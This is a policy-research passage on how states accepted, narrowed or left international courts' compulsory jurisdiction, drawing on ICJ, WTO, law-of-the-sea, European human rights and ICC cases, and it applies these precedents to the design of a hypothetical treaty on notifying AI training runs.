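France, the United States and Britain had all accepted the optional clause of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) when other countries sued them over nuclear weapons or the use of force. All three denied that the Court could hear the case. France and the United States later withdrew their acceptance, while Britain kept its acceptance but added new exclusions. Governments have also raised security objections before the tribunals of the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, where jurisdiction comes with membership. Judges there have insisted on examining the objections themselves and have accepted several.

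### French nuclear tests in the Pacific

In the early 1970s France was testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over Mururoa, an atoll in French Polynesia. Australia and New Zealand sued in May 1973. They complained that radioactive fallout was reaching their territory and asked the Court to declare the tests unlawful.

France's declaration of 1966 excluded disputes over activities connected with national defence, as Vermeer and Akande note. To avoid this exclusion, Australia and New Zealand also relied on the General Act of 1928, a treaty for settling disputes of all kinds, under which France had made no such exclusion. France took no part in the hearings, but replied by letter that its nuclear tests were plainly a defence matter and that the General Act had lapsed with the League of Nations.

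In June 1973 the Court voted eight to six for an interim order that France should avoid tests whose fallout would reach the two countries. France carried out more tests that summer and in 1974. In January 1974 it ended its declaration and withdrew from the General Act, but this came too late to affect cases already before the Court.

The judges never ruled on the defence exclusion. During 1974 the French president and his ministers announced that France would test only underground after that year's series. In December the Court held, by nine votes to six, that these public statements legally bound France. This gave Australia and New Zealand what they wanted, so the Court had nothing left to decide. France held no more atmospheric tests. It is hard to tell how much the lawsuit contributed, because France was already preparing to test underground and faced protests across the Pacific. When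 France resumed underground testing in 1995, New Zealand asked the Court to reopen the case, but the judges refused because the 1974 judgment had concerned only atmospheric tests. France has not accepted the optional clause again.

### Nicaragua and the American withdrawal

Nicaragua sued the United States on 9 April 1984 for arming and training the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and for mining its harbours. The United States had tried at the last minute to remove disputes about Central America from its declaration accepting compulsory jurisdiction, but the case went ahead.

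The United States also denied that Nicaragua had ever accepted compulsory jurisdiction. Nicaragua had signed an unconditional declaration for the predecessor of the International Court of Justice in 1929, and in 1939 it had telegraphed that it had ratified the necessary protocol. But the League of Nations had no record of receiving the document. Nicaragua's representative suggested that it might have been sent by sea and lost to wartime attacks on shipping. In its 1984 judgment, the Court decided that the declaration was valid, partly because official publications had for decades listed Nicaragua as bound and it had never objected.

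The United States also objected more broadly that a court should stay out of an ongoing armed conflict. It argued that the matter belonged to the UN Security Council and that judges could not establish the facts during the fighting. In November 1984 the Court found by 11 votes to five that it had jurisdiction under the optional clause, and all 16 judges, including the American one, agreed that Nicaragua's application was admissible. The Court reasoned that it could decide the legal questions while the Council handled the political ones, and that any difficulty in establishing the facts would mainly affect Nicaragua, which had to prove them.

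In January 1985 the United States announced that it would take no further part in the case, and in October it gave six months' notice to end its declaration. According to Vermeer and Akande, the State Department's legal adviser defended this by arguing that the country needed to protect itself and its allies, and that the Court was weak at assessing facts during hostilities.

The judges continued without the United States and found in 1986 that it had unlawfully used force and intervened in Nicaragua. They rejected its claim to have been defending El Salvador and other neighbours. An American reservation on multilateral treaties prevented them from applying the UN Charter, but they found much the same duties in customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through their general practice. If state B's declaration, in the earlier example, excluded disputes about the notification treaty,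 B would run less risk of being held to a similar duty under customary law, because state A could invoke no settled customary rule requiring notice of AI training.

The Court also applied a 1956 friendship treaty between the United States and Nicaragua, which allowed measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests. The judges contrasted this with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which allows action that a government "considers necessary". Because the friendship treaty lacked that wording, the judges could decide for themselves whether a measure was necessary. They found that neither the mining of Nicaragua's harbours nor the American trade embargo was. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance with the judgment, and Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991 after a change of government.

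### The Marshall Islands and nuclear disarmament

In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons after the Second World War, filed applications against all nine nuclear-armed states, claiming that they had failed in their duty to negotiate on disarmament. The Court could take up only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan, because those three had made declarations accepting its compulsory jurisdiction and none of the other six agreed to appear. Britain is a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which contains the duty to negotiate. India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, so the Marshall Islands argued that customary law imposed the same duty on them.

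The three governments objected, among other things, that no dispute had existed before the Marshall Islands sued. The Court agreed in October 2016, holding that a dispute exists only if the respondent was aware, or could not have been unaware, that the applicant positively opposed its views. Two months before filing, the Marshall Islands had told a conference in Mexico that the nuclear powers were failing in their legal obligations, but the majority thought this too general to reveal a dispute with any one of them. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president decided it for Britain with his casting vote. India and Pakistan each won by nine votes to seven.

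The Marshall Islands could have fixed this defect by sending three letters and suing again, so the governments narrowed their acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. In 2017 Britain introduced its six-month notice requirement and excluded disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept the Court's jurisdiction in the same case. A minister explained that nobody could meaningfully judge Britain's conduct in isolation. The same year, Pakistan excluded "all matters related to the national security" of the country. In 2019 India extended its exclusion of armed hostilities to measures that protect national security and defence. It also excluded disputes about multilateral treaties it has not joined.

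The British condition on nuclear disputes may be useful to people drafting an AI agreement, because the United States and China would each fear being the only one subject to the court's jurisdiction. The ICJ Statute lets a state make its declaration conditional on acceptance by particular other states. Vermeer and Akande trace this option to a Brazilian proposal for the Court's predecessor, which would have let a government wait until, for example, the great powers had joined. If two states each named the other, their declarations would take effect together.

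### How much military reservations exclude

By Vermeer and Akande's count, 16 of the 74 declarations in 2019 excluded disputes about armed conflict or military matters. Ten of the 16 were among the 37 declarations made since 1990. The exclusions vary considerably, and several would not help B.

| Declaration | What it excludes | Would it cover a company's training run? |
|---|---|---|
| Malawi | Disputes arising from military occupation | No |
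| Lithuania (2012) | Certain operations under decisions of international security organizations | No |
| Germany (2008) | Deployments abroad and military use of German territory | Only if the run served such a use |
| India (2019) | Armed hostilities and measures to protect national security and defence | Possibly |
| Pakistan (2017) | Armed conflict and all matters related to national security | Probably, if the model had a serious military use |

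Governments may make such exclusions because they want to keep their freedom to use force, or because they suspect that the ICJ would reject their view of the law. Some are protecting their allies. Germany, for instance, wanted to prevent lawsuits over other NATO members using its airspace and bases, as they did during the Iraq War. In Spain's fishing case against Canada, the Court accepted that states sometimes make reservations because they feel vulnerable about the legality of what they are doing.

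### The security exception in trade law

A government that joins the WTO also accepts its dispute system and cannot opt out. A panel, usually of three people, hears the complaint. If the losing government does not comply with the ruling, the winner can get permission to retaliate, for example by raising tariffs. The WTO has 166 members, including the United States, China and Russia, so this is one of the widest grants of compulsory jurisdiction that states have made.

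Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), reprinted in *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025), is a security exception. It lets a member withhold any information if the member considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. A member may also take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect those interests, provided that the action concerns nuclear materials or arms and military supplies, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". A separate clause covers action under the UN Charter. The WTO agreements on services and intellectual property have nearly identical exceptions.

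No panel had to interpret this article until Ukraine sued Russia in 2016. After Russia annexed Crimea and fighting began in eastern Ukraine, it restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Lorries and trains had to detour through Belarus and carry special seals and registration cards, and some goods could not cross at all.

Russia argued that each government alone decides what its security requires, and that the panel should only record that Russia had invoked Article XXI. It did not try to show that these restrictions complied with trade rules. The United States, a third party, supported much of Russia's argument and said that no legal standard existed for judging a government's decision about its own security. China thought that the panel could review Russia's claim but should use "extreme caution", and that governments must invoke the exception in good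 faith.

The panel published its ruling in April 2019. It asked how much of the article the words "which it considers" govern. They might let a government decide only whether an action is necessary, or also which security interests are essential, or even whether there is an emergency. The panel rejected the widest reading because the article lists particular circumstances to limit what governments can do, and the list would be pointless if each government decided for itself whether it was at war. The negotiating records from 1947 supported this view. An American delegate had warned that an exception for anything a member called a security measure "would permit anything under the sun".

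A panel can therefore decide whether an emergency exists. An emergency must involve armed conflict, the danger of it, a serious crisis or general instability around a state. An ordinary political or economic quarrel is not enough. Once there is an emergency, the government has wide discretion to define its essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith. The panel derived two modest requirements from this duty. The government must describe those interests clearly enough to show that they are genuine, in more detail the further the situation is from war. Its measures must also have a plausible connection with those interests. If they do, the government decides whether the measures are necessary.

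Russia passed this test and won, although it told the panel very little. To avoid disclosing secrets, its lawyers described a "hypothetical" country facing unrest in a neighboring country, refugees crossing the border and foreign sanctions. Asked how closely this matched reality, they cited a report on Ukraine's trade policy that included a paragraph about Crimea and the war. The panel called Russia's explanation "minimally satisfactory", which was enough because the UN General Assembly had already recognized the armed conflict.

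A test that Russia could pass so easily may not catch much abuse. *Separating the Political from the Economic* finds obvious economic motives for the transit restrictions and questions both their plausibility as security measures and Russia's good faith. But in 2020 Saudi Arabia failed part of the test. It had cut all ties with Qatar, invoking its need to protect itself from terrorism and extremism. Qatar complained that its sports broadcaster could not hire Saudi lawyers to defend its copyrights, and that the Saudi authorities refused to prosecute beoutQ, a pirate operation that copied the broadcaster's programmes. The panel accepted that keeping Saudi lawyers away from a Qatari company could be part of breaking off relations, but it found no plausible connection between Saudi security and the refusal to prosecute beoutQ.

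### American rejection and the loss of appeals

WTO members adopted the Russian ruling on 26 April 2019. Russia had denied that the panel could review its actions at all, but it praised the result as well balanced. The European Union, Canada and Australia also welcomed the ruling. The United States found it unpersuasive and repeated its view, which it said it had held for over 70 years, that each member could judge its own security needs. It also complained that the panel had made Russia's case for it, which was a fair criticism because the panel had so little explanation to work with.

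In December 2022 the United States lost cases of its own, when panels rejected its security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium and of a rule that goods from Hong Kong must be labelled "China". The panels found no emergency in international relations that could justify either measure. The United States appealed, which in practice ended the cases because no one was left to hear appeals.

The WTO's Appellate Body used to have seven members, three of whom had to hear each case. The United States blocked new appointments, complaining that the body exceeded its powers, and by December 2019 too few members remained to hear an appeal. WTO jurisdiction is still compulsory in the sense that no government can refuse a panel, but a panel's ruling cannot be adopted while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can block the ruling by appealing. The European Union, China and many others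 have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them.

In December 2025 the American trade office, USTR (2025), told other WTO members that what a country's security interests are, and whether they are essential, are subjective questions that only its own government can answer. The following March, the United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) proposed an official interpretation of the security exception under which a panel would no longer review a government's claim and would only note in its report that the government had made it. Russia had asked for the same thing in 2017 and 2018. The United States also made a practical argument that litigation was futile, because no government would withdraw a measure it thought vital to its security, and would only draw a trade organization into politics.

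Other countries have reason to be wary of such an exception. The Lowy Institute's *US has finally paid its WTO fees* points out that one of the American president's main powers to set tariffs comes from a 1962 national security law, so the exception could shelter much of US trade policy. The WTO's ministerial conference that spring achieved relatively little, according to Policy Interns' *Wishing to Overhaul American-Led WTO Reform Post-MC14* (2026).

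The Biden administration had sought similar freedom but offered something in return. Under WTO law, a member can sometimes claim that another member's measure deprived it of an expected benefit even though the measure broke no rule. In December 2024 the United States proposed using these "non-violation" claims for security disputes. The country that imposed the measure could keep it, and the injured country could seek help working out an appropriate rebalancing, perhaps by withdrawing a trade benefit of similar value. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog post *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) raises the question of whether the Trump administration still supports this remedy, which its March proposal on the security exception did not mention.

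### China's case against American chip controls

One pending WTO case concerns the hardware for training AI. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment. On 12 December China requested consultations, the first step in a WTO dispute (DS615). It alleged, among other things, that the controls discriminated between trading partners and broke the general ban on restricting exports. China's commerce ministry called the case a necessary way to defend its legitimate interests (Inquirer, *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs*).

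Taiwan, whose companies earned 26% of the world's semiconductor revenue in 2021, asked to join the consultations. The American ambassador to the WTO, María Pagán (2023), agreed in a letter but repeated that WTO panels could not review or resolve national security issues. USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* still listed the case as pending in January 2026. Its last entries are two American letters from February 2023, and it mentions no panel.

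China has reason not to hurry, since the United States could block an unfavorable ruling by appealing. Beijing also restricts exports on security grounds and may not want a strict precedent. A panel that did hear the case might not need to find an emergency, because the United States could argue that the controls concern goods that indirectly supply a military establishment. The panel in the Russian case thought that judges could check such a connection objectively, and that it had to be close and genuine. Since the same chips can train both a weapons system and a translation service, the outcome would depend heavily on whether the panel looked at each buyer or at what the chips could do for China's army as a whole.

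### Military activities at sea

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has about 170 parties, among them China and Russia but not the United States. By joining, they agree that another party can take most disputes about the convention to a court or arbitral tribunal. Under Article 298, a state may opt out for a few kinds of dispute, including those about military activities, by making a written declaration at any time. Russia and China have done so. The convention does not define "military activities", nor does it let a state decide for itself what the term covers.

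The Philippines tested the Chinese opt-out in the South China Sea arbitration, which ended in 2016. China had built an artificial island with a long runway on Mischief Reef, and the tribunal could easily have treated it as a military base. But Chinese officials had repeatedly described the construction as civilian. The tribunal accepted this, decided that the opt-out did not apply and ruled against China. It declined to rule on events at Second Thomas Shoal, where Chinese government ships had tried to stop supplies from reaching Philippine marines on a grounded warship, because it saw this as a typical military situation. China took no part in the arbitration and has never accepted the award.

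In another case, Russian forces fired on three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait in November 2018 and seized them with 24 people on board. When Ukraine went to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, Russia argued that the tribunal lacked jurisdiction because Russia had excluded disputes over military activities. The judges held that the use of warships did not by itself make the dispute military. They looked at what had happened and provisionally saw a dispute over passage that Russia had handled as law enforcement, for instance by prosecuting the sailors for crossing its border illegally. In May 2019 they ordered Russia to release the crews and the ships. Russia did so later that year, but it returned the sailors in a prisoner exchange and did not acknowledge the order as the reason.

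The arbitral tribunal that later took over the case was more cautious. In 2022 it held that the confrontation at sea was a military activity and therefore outside its jurisdiction, but that the subsequent detention of the ships and sailors was not a military activity. It left the exact dividing line for a later stage.

If an AI agreement had an opt-out like this one, B could not rely on it just because soldiers guarded the data centre. B's own statements would also count, so if it had told investors and foreign customers that the site was purely commercial, it would have trouble calling the site military after A sued. But governments might respond by calling every large data centre a defence asset from the start.

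### A security exception for AI training

Governments would be unlikely to let outside judges rule on their training commitments without some way to protect military work. Vermeer and Akande observe that states often object so strongly to litigating particular disputes that they would make no declaration at all without an exclusion. In 1970, Canada excluded disputes over its coastal fishing and pollution measures. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau, whom Penny quotes, explained to the House of Commons that Canada would not litigate vital issues on which the law was "either inadequate or non-existent". The law on AI training is at least as undeveloped. Trudeau hoped that the exclusion would be temporary. Canada dropped it in 1985, but set a new cut-off date that arguably kept the older measures outside the Court's jurisdiction.

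The argument is stronger for AI than it was for fisheries, because a data centre can train a model for a bank one month and for an air force the next. Notice of the second run could reveal to a rival what the air force was working on. Existing AI instruments already exclude most military and security work.

But if governments could apply the exception as they liked, the obligation would bind them very little. Nearly any advanced model has some military use, so B could withhold notice of every large run. A could never show that B had broken its promise, because B itself would decide whether the promise applied. The panel in the Russian case also objected to a wholly self-judging exception because a member's duties would then depend on "a mere expression of the unilateral will of that Member".

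Defenders of self-judging exceptions can answer that governments have used Article XXI sparingly. The panel surveyed its earlier uses in emergencies and found that most had involved armed conflict or an acute crisis. Each government knew that others could copy any abuse. This discouraged misuse because trade restrictions are public and other governments can respond to them, whereas A may never hear about a secret training run. Drafters could partly solve this problem by requiring a state to announce each use of the exception. The WTO's services agreement already requires members to inform the others of security measures "to the fullest extent possible". Such a rule would make it hard for B to invoke the exception, since it has been denying that any training took place.

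A middle course is to let the state judge its own security needs while a tribunal checks that it does so in good faith. The ICJ did this in 2008, in a case that Djibouti brought against France. Under a treaty on criminal investigations, France could refuse to hand over evidence if it considered that doing so might harm its security or other essential interests. The Court held that France had to use this discretion in good faith, and accepted that France's reasons fell within the exception. But it found that France had broken a separate duty to tell Djibouti its reasons.

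An AI agreement could combine a duty to give reasons with the two requirements from the Russian case. The agreement would need its own list of circumstances, because a wartime exception would not cover a secret defence project in peacetime. If it let a state withhold notice of training runs ordered by its armed forces, a tribunal would ask whether B's forces had really ordered the run, what interest B was protecting and whether secrecy could plausibly protect it. B would win if the model was meant to guide air defences, even if the judges thought a short notice to A would have done no harm. But B would lose if the company had trained a shopping assistant and was already advertising it.

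Proof would be harder than in the Russian case, where everyone knew about the war. B's best evidence might be a classified contract. Judges could hold closed hearings or ask a few experts with security clearance to confirm that the contract was genuine. The WTO panel report *Russia* (2019) mentions special procedures for confidential business information, but a government would want much stronger protection for military plans. If the treaty also copied the GATT rule on withholding information, B could refuse to produce the contract. The tribunal would then need the power to treat an unexplained refusal as evidence against B. It would also have to work faster. The Russian case took more than two and a half years from Ukraine's first request to the ruling, while B's suspected training run would have taken about five months.

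Good-faith review is still the best of these options, because it would rule out the least credible excuses without asking judges to decide what a country's defence requires. Its main weakness is that states may not accept it. The United States rejects even this light review for trade and is unlikely to accept more for AI. China's position in the Russian case was close to the middle course, but its response to the South China Sea award suggests it might not accept a ruling against it.

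The two governments might find the Biden administration's trade proposal easier to accept. A tribunal would measure what A had lost and let A suspend a commitment of similar value, without reviewing B's security decision. In a trade dispute, that might mean a higher tariff. Under a training agreement, the obvious equivalent would be an unannounced training run in A, but both countries would then have another model to worry about. So the drafters would have to link the agreement to something else that B wanted and A could safely withhold, such as chips or access to A's market.

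## Consent given later: individual petition in Europe and the International Criminal Court

A government wary of a court can exclude certain disputes, as Britain and India did over nuclear weapons, or delay its consent. Some parties to the European Convention on Human Rights waited decades before they let people complain about them to an outside body, but since 1998 no party has been able to refuse. The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for the gravest international crimes, lets new members delay its jurisdiction over war crimes for seven years.

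### How petition became compulsory in Europe

In May 1948 campaigners for European unity met at The Hague and called for a charter of rights and a court that any citizen could turn to. Critics expected frivolous lawsuits and political abuse, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to Protocol No. 11* (1994), so the campaigners' 1949 draft added a commission to filter complaints before they reached the court. Governments readily accepted the commission, but several saw no need for a court or opposed individual petition. The Convention they signed in November 1950 made both optional.

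Under this system, a person who had tried every remedy at home could petition the European Commission of Human Rights if the accused state had agreed to allow such petitions. The Commission decided whether to admit the complaint, established the facts, tried to arrange a settlement and gave an opinion. If the accused state had also accepted the Court's jurisdiction, the Commission or a state concerned could then send the case to the Court, but the person who had complained could not. A committee of government ministers decided the cases that never reached the Court.

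The acceptance dates below come mainly from two answers to members of the British Parliament, both in Hansard (1985). One lists acceptances of petition, and the other includes acceptances of the Court.

| State | Compulsory petition and court in 1950 | Accepted petition | Accepted the Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Opposed one or both | 1952 | 1966 |
| Denmark | Opposed one or both | 1953 | 1953 |
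| Ireland | Supported both | 1953 | 1953 |
| West Germany | Supported both | 1955 | 1955 |
| Netherlands | Opposed one or both | 1960 | 1954 |
| Britain | Opposed one or both | 1966 | 1966 |
| Italy | Supported both | 1973 | 1973 |
| France | Supported both | 1981 | 1974 |
| Turkey | Opposed one or both | 1987 | 1990 |

Britain ratified the Convention in March 1951 but did not accept either option for almost 15 years. It then accepted both for only a few years at a time. Acceptance placed little burden on the government at first. Hansard (1969) records that people in Britain had sent 148 petitions by the end of 1968. The Commission had asked the government to respond to 30 of them and had so far admitted one.

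In 1975 the Court began to rule against Britain on matters such as prisoners' access to lawyers and newspapers' freedom to report. The legal historian Ed Bates (2011), in *What was the point of the European Convention on Human Rights?*, describes a cabinet debate in late 1980, when Margaret Thatcher's ministers heard that the Court was "interfering with the exercise of parliamentary sovereignty". They could have let Britain's acceptance lapse, but in 1981 they renewed it for five years.

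France accepted the Court's jurisdiction when it ratified the Convention in 1974, but did not allow individual petition until October 1981, a few months after François Mitterrand became president. Turkey had been a party to the Convention since 1954, according to The Open University's *The terms of the European Convention on Human Rights*, and waited nearly 33 years to allow individual petition. Its declaration of January 1987 lasted three years and covered only events on Turkey's own territory, which excluded northern Cyprus, where its army had been in control since 1974.

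Titina Loizidou, a Greek Cypriot who could not return to her land in the north, complained despite the territorial limit on Turkey's acceptance. In 1995 the European Court of Human Rights held that a state could limit its acceptance in time but not to certain places. It struck out the territorial limit and kept the rest of Turkey's acceptance in force, so Turkey faced more review than it had agreed to. Turkey stayed in the Convention and paid Loizidou more than €1 million in 2003. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) has been far more deferential, and once applied a French reservation that let the French government decide which disputes the reservation covered.

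By then individual petition was no longer optional. The number of complaints the Commission registered had risen from 404 in 1981 to 2,037 in 1993, and a final decision took more than five years on average. Governments had decided to replace the Commission and the part-time Court with one full-time court, and had asked the drafters of this reform, Protocol 11, to consider whether petition should stay optional. Britain argued that it should, because the threat that states might not renew their acceptance would discourage the judges from taking too much power. Bates writes that Britain was virtually alone in this view.

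Protocol 11 took effect on 1 November 1998, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms*, and let individuals go directly to the Court. The existing members had all accepted individual petition already, but they could no longer let their acceptance lapse. A government that wants to avoid petition now has to leave the whole Convention, on six months' notice. When the backlog of cases grew again, the drafters of a further reform decided to leave the individual's right to apply unchanged. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to Protocol No. 14* describes that right as one of the system's "principal and unique features".

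### Did new democracies bind their successors?

The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, in *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes*, tests three explanations for the Convention against the negotiating records. Most of the long-established democracies, including Britain, resisted binding review, though they should have led the campaign for it if great powers had imposed the Convention or if established democracies had spread their ideals. Six governments whose democracies dated from after 1920 (Austria, France, Iceland, Ireland, Italy and West Germany) wanted both compulsory petition and a compulsory court. Of the seven older democracies, only Belgium joined them, and only late in the negotiations. Greece and Turkey, whose democracies were not yet secure, were also opposed.

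Moravcsik argues that a government in a new democracy may fear its successors more than it fears judges, so it accepts outside review to make it harder for a later government to destroy democracy from within. Pierre-Henri Teitgen, the Convention's leading French advocate, asked whether Fascism would have triumphed in Italy if the murder of the socialist politician Giacomo Matteotti had led to an international trial. He was also thinking of contemporary France, where the Communists were the most popular party.

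British ministers had no comparable fear about their own country, so they saw only the inconvenience of individual petition. Officials warned that it would invite lawsuits from "Communists, crooks, and cranks of every type". Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin told his negotiators to veto compulsory petition even if no other country supported them. Yet the Foreign Office believed that British law already complied with the Convention in all but a few trivial cases.

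This account fits the positions governments took in 1950 well, but it fits the dates when they later accepted petition less well. Italy and France both supported compulsory petition, yet Italy did not accept it voluntarily until 1973 and France until 1981. On average, the seven supporters accepted petition in 1961, four years later than the six older democracies that had opposed binding review or abstained. Italy and France account for the whole difference, but they were the two largest supporters apart from West Germany. France had a strong reason to wait, because it was at war in Algeria from 1954 to 1962 and petitions would have exposed its army's treatment of prisoners. *Why Governments Cede Sovereignty* makes the related criticism that several studies, including Moravcsik's, examined decisions that did not necessarily give an institution real authority over governments.

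Later members offer better evidence for his theory. Portugal accepted both petition and the Court on 9 November 1978, four years after its dictatorship fell. Bulgaria, Slovakia and Slovenia, all recently democratic, were the first to ratify Protocol 11. But eastern European governments also wanted to join the European Union, and the Council of Europe expected its new members to accept review. Their ratifications therefore don't show whether their leaders wanted to protect democracy or mainly wanted access to western markets.

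The attraction of membership is easier to see in Turkey, which applied to join the European Community, the EU's forerunner, in April 1987, less than three months after accepting individual petition. Turkey had returned to elected government in 1983, after three years of military rule, so it could have accepted petition to bind future generals. But a government mainly trying to restrain its successors would probably not have limited its consent to three years and excluded its army in Cyprus.

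The official papers suggest that Britain renewed its acceptance of petition for a less idealistic reason than socialisation, in which governments come to accept a rule because their neighbours treat it as normal. Bates found resentment of the Court in the papers, especially at the Home Office, and a judgment that Britain would gain more politically by staying than by leaving. The renewals look like socialisation because 13 other countries accepted petition by the time of the 1980 debate. Moravcsik concedes that his theory cannot be the main reason the system later grew, because governments accepted more review as they became more confident that their democracies were safe.

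The wish to bind successors thus explains which governments asked for compulsory review in 1950, while membership and the embarrassment of leaving better explain which ones accepted it later. An American president who wanted limits on AI training might likewise accept a court partly to stop the next president from dropping them. But the two leading AI powers don't belong to any organization comparable to the Council of Europe or the EU, so the next president would lose much less by leaving.

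### Emergencies and secret evidence

Article 15 of the Convention lets a state suspend some of its duties in a "war or other public emergency threatening the life of the nation". This is called derogation. The state may go only as far as the situation strictly requires, must tell the Council of Europe's Secretary General what it has done and why, and may never suspend the bans on torture and slavery.

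The Court reviews these claims itself. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain derogated so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In *A and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the judges deferred to Britain's view that there was an emergency, but they found the detentions disproportionate because Britain had not detained its own citizens who posed a similar threat. This test is stricter than the one Russia passed at the World Trade Organization, where a plausible connection between the measures and security was enough.

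The British case also concerned secret evidence, because the detainees could not see some of the material against them. Special advocates, who were lawyers with security clearance, could see it and challenge it in closed hearings, but afterwards could not freely discuss it with the men they represented. The Court accepted this as long as each detainee knew enough about the allegations to give his advocate useful instructions. It ruled in favour of four detainees who had received only general assertions.

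Sometimes a government withholds evidence from the Court itself. Relatives of Polish prisoners shot by the Soviet secret police in 1940 complained about Russia's investigation of the killings. Russia refused to give the judges the decision that closed the investigation, saying it was classified. In 2013 the Court held that Russia had broken its duty to cooperate, because it had not explained what security interest was at stake and could have supplied an edited version. Russia still did not produce the document. When Poland withheld information about a secret American prison on its territory, the judges drew conclusions from its silence, relied on flight records and other public evidence, and ruled against Poland in 2014.

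These cases are precedents for a tribunal seeking state B's classified contract for the suspected training run. But flights leave records in several countries, while the company and its government hold most records of a training run.

### The UN's optional complaint procedures

Outside the European system, individuals can complain to eight UN committees on subjects such as torture, racial discrimination and the rights of women. A state has to accept each procedure separately, and the committees' findings are not binding judgments. About two-thirds of the parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights have joined its Optional Protocol, the oldest of the broad procedures, but the main AI powers are less willing to accept such complaints.

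| State | Optional Protocol to the Covenant | Other UN complaint procedures |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No | None |
| China | No, and has not ratified the Covenant | None |
| Britain | No | Women's rights and disability |
| France, Germany, Canada, South Korea | Yes | Several |
| Japan, India | No | None |

Britain accepts binding judgments from the European Court of Human Rights but, oddly, refuses to allow petitions to the Human Rights Committee, which can only make recommendations. One reason may be that refusing has few consequences for Britain. A democracy can do without either kind of petition, as Japan and India do.

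A state may also leave a system when reviewers reject the limits of its consent, as happened at the UN. Trinidad and Tobago left the Optional Protocol in 1998 and rejoined the same day with a reservation that excluded complaints from prisoners under sentence of death. The next year, the Human Rights Committee held the reservation invalid and went on to consider a prisoner's complaint, much as the European Court had done with Loizidou's. Trinidad and Tobago left the Protocol for good in 2000. Leaving did not put membership of an economic community at risk, and the country remained a party to the Covenant.

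### Who might petition about AI training

A person harmed by an AI model would be an obvious applicant. Suppose a company in B skips the safety test that a treaty requires, and criminals later use its model to shut down a hospital. An injured patient would want compensation, and perhaps an order that B enforce the test before the company trains another model. She would have to show that B had failed in a duty owed to her, and that the test would probably have prevented the attack. Article 34 of the Convention, whose present form dates from the Council of Europe's *Protocol No. 11* (1994), requires an applicant to claim to be the victim of a violation.

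A victim is much harder to find before anyone uses the model. Climate lawsuits raise the same difficulty. In 2024 the European Court ruled that Switzerland had done too little about climate change, in a case brought by an association of older women and four of its members. The court refused to treat the four as victims, because climate change did not affect them severely enough as individuals, but it let the association sue. An AI agreement could give the same right to associations that meet certain conditions. An order to carry out the missing test would be a useful remedy, whereas money would make little sense for a risk that everyone shares.

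A laboratory employee would have a simpler case, because a government that jails her or lets her employer dismiss her for reporting a training run has injured her personally. She would need protection while the case continued, and afterwards release, compensation or her job back. The European Court already hears such complaints as free expression cases. In 2023 it ruled for Raphaël Halet, whom Luxembourg's courts had fined €1,000 for leaking his employer's tax documents to a journalist. It weighed the public interest in the documents against the harm to the employer, and awarded him €15,000 in damages. An engineer who disclosed model weights as evidence would probably fare worse than one who disclosed only the date and size of a run.

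None of the main AI texts gives either applicant an international hearing. At most they offer individuals domestic remedies, complaints to regulators or, in Baker and colleagues' proposal, rewards and shelter for employees who inform inspectors. An engineer in Paris or London could at least apply to the European Court of Human Rights under the rights she already has. An engineer in San Francisco or Beijing has no such court. If her government jailed her, she could complain to the UN Working Group on Arbitrary Detention, which does not need the state's prior consent, but its opinions are not binding. An American could also go to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, whose recommendations the US government does not regard as binding.

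### Two delays at the International Criminal Court

The ICC can try people for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes committed since July 2002, if the crime took place on a member's territory or the accused is a member's national. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, allows no reservations and gives no immunity to heads of state. The prosecutor can open investigations without a government's request. Members' main protection is complementarity, the rule that the ICC may act only when national authorities are unwilling or unable to genuinely investigate or prosecute.

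Article 124 softened these terms. When joining, a state could declare that for seven years it would not accept jurisdiction over war crimes by its nationals or on its territory. The Court still had jurisdiction over genocide and crimes against humanity. France, which often sent soldiers abroad, had insisted on the article during the negotiations. It made a declaration when it ratified in 2000 and withdrew it in 2008, about a year before it would have expired. Colombia joined in 2002, during a long civil war, and also made a declaration. When it expired, the prosecutor could examine war crimes committed there from November 2009 onwards, but those of the previous seven years remained permanently outside the Court's jurisdiction.

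In 2015 the members voted to delete Article 124, but the deletion needs ratification by seven-eighths of them and has not taken effect. Ukraine could therefore use the article when it joined, with effect from January 2025. Its declaration covers only crimes by its own citizens, so it is meant to leave Russian soldiers in Ukraine exposed to prosecution. Reciprocity would let Russia use the same exclusion before the ICJ, but it does not help a soldier on trial at the ICC.

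The negotiators of 1998 included the crime of aggression in the Rome Statute but could not agree on a definition. In 2010, at a conference in Kampala, the members defined it as planning or waging a war that manifestly violates the UN Charter, and limited it to people who control a state's political or military action. They also delayed the court's jurisdiction over the crime until 30 states had ratified the change and the members had made another decision, no earlier than 2017.

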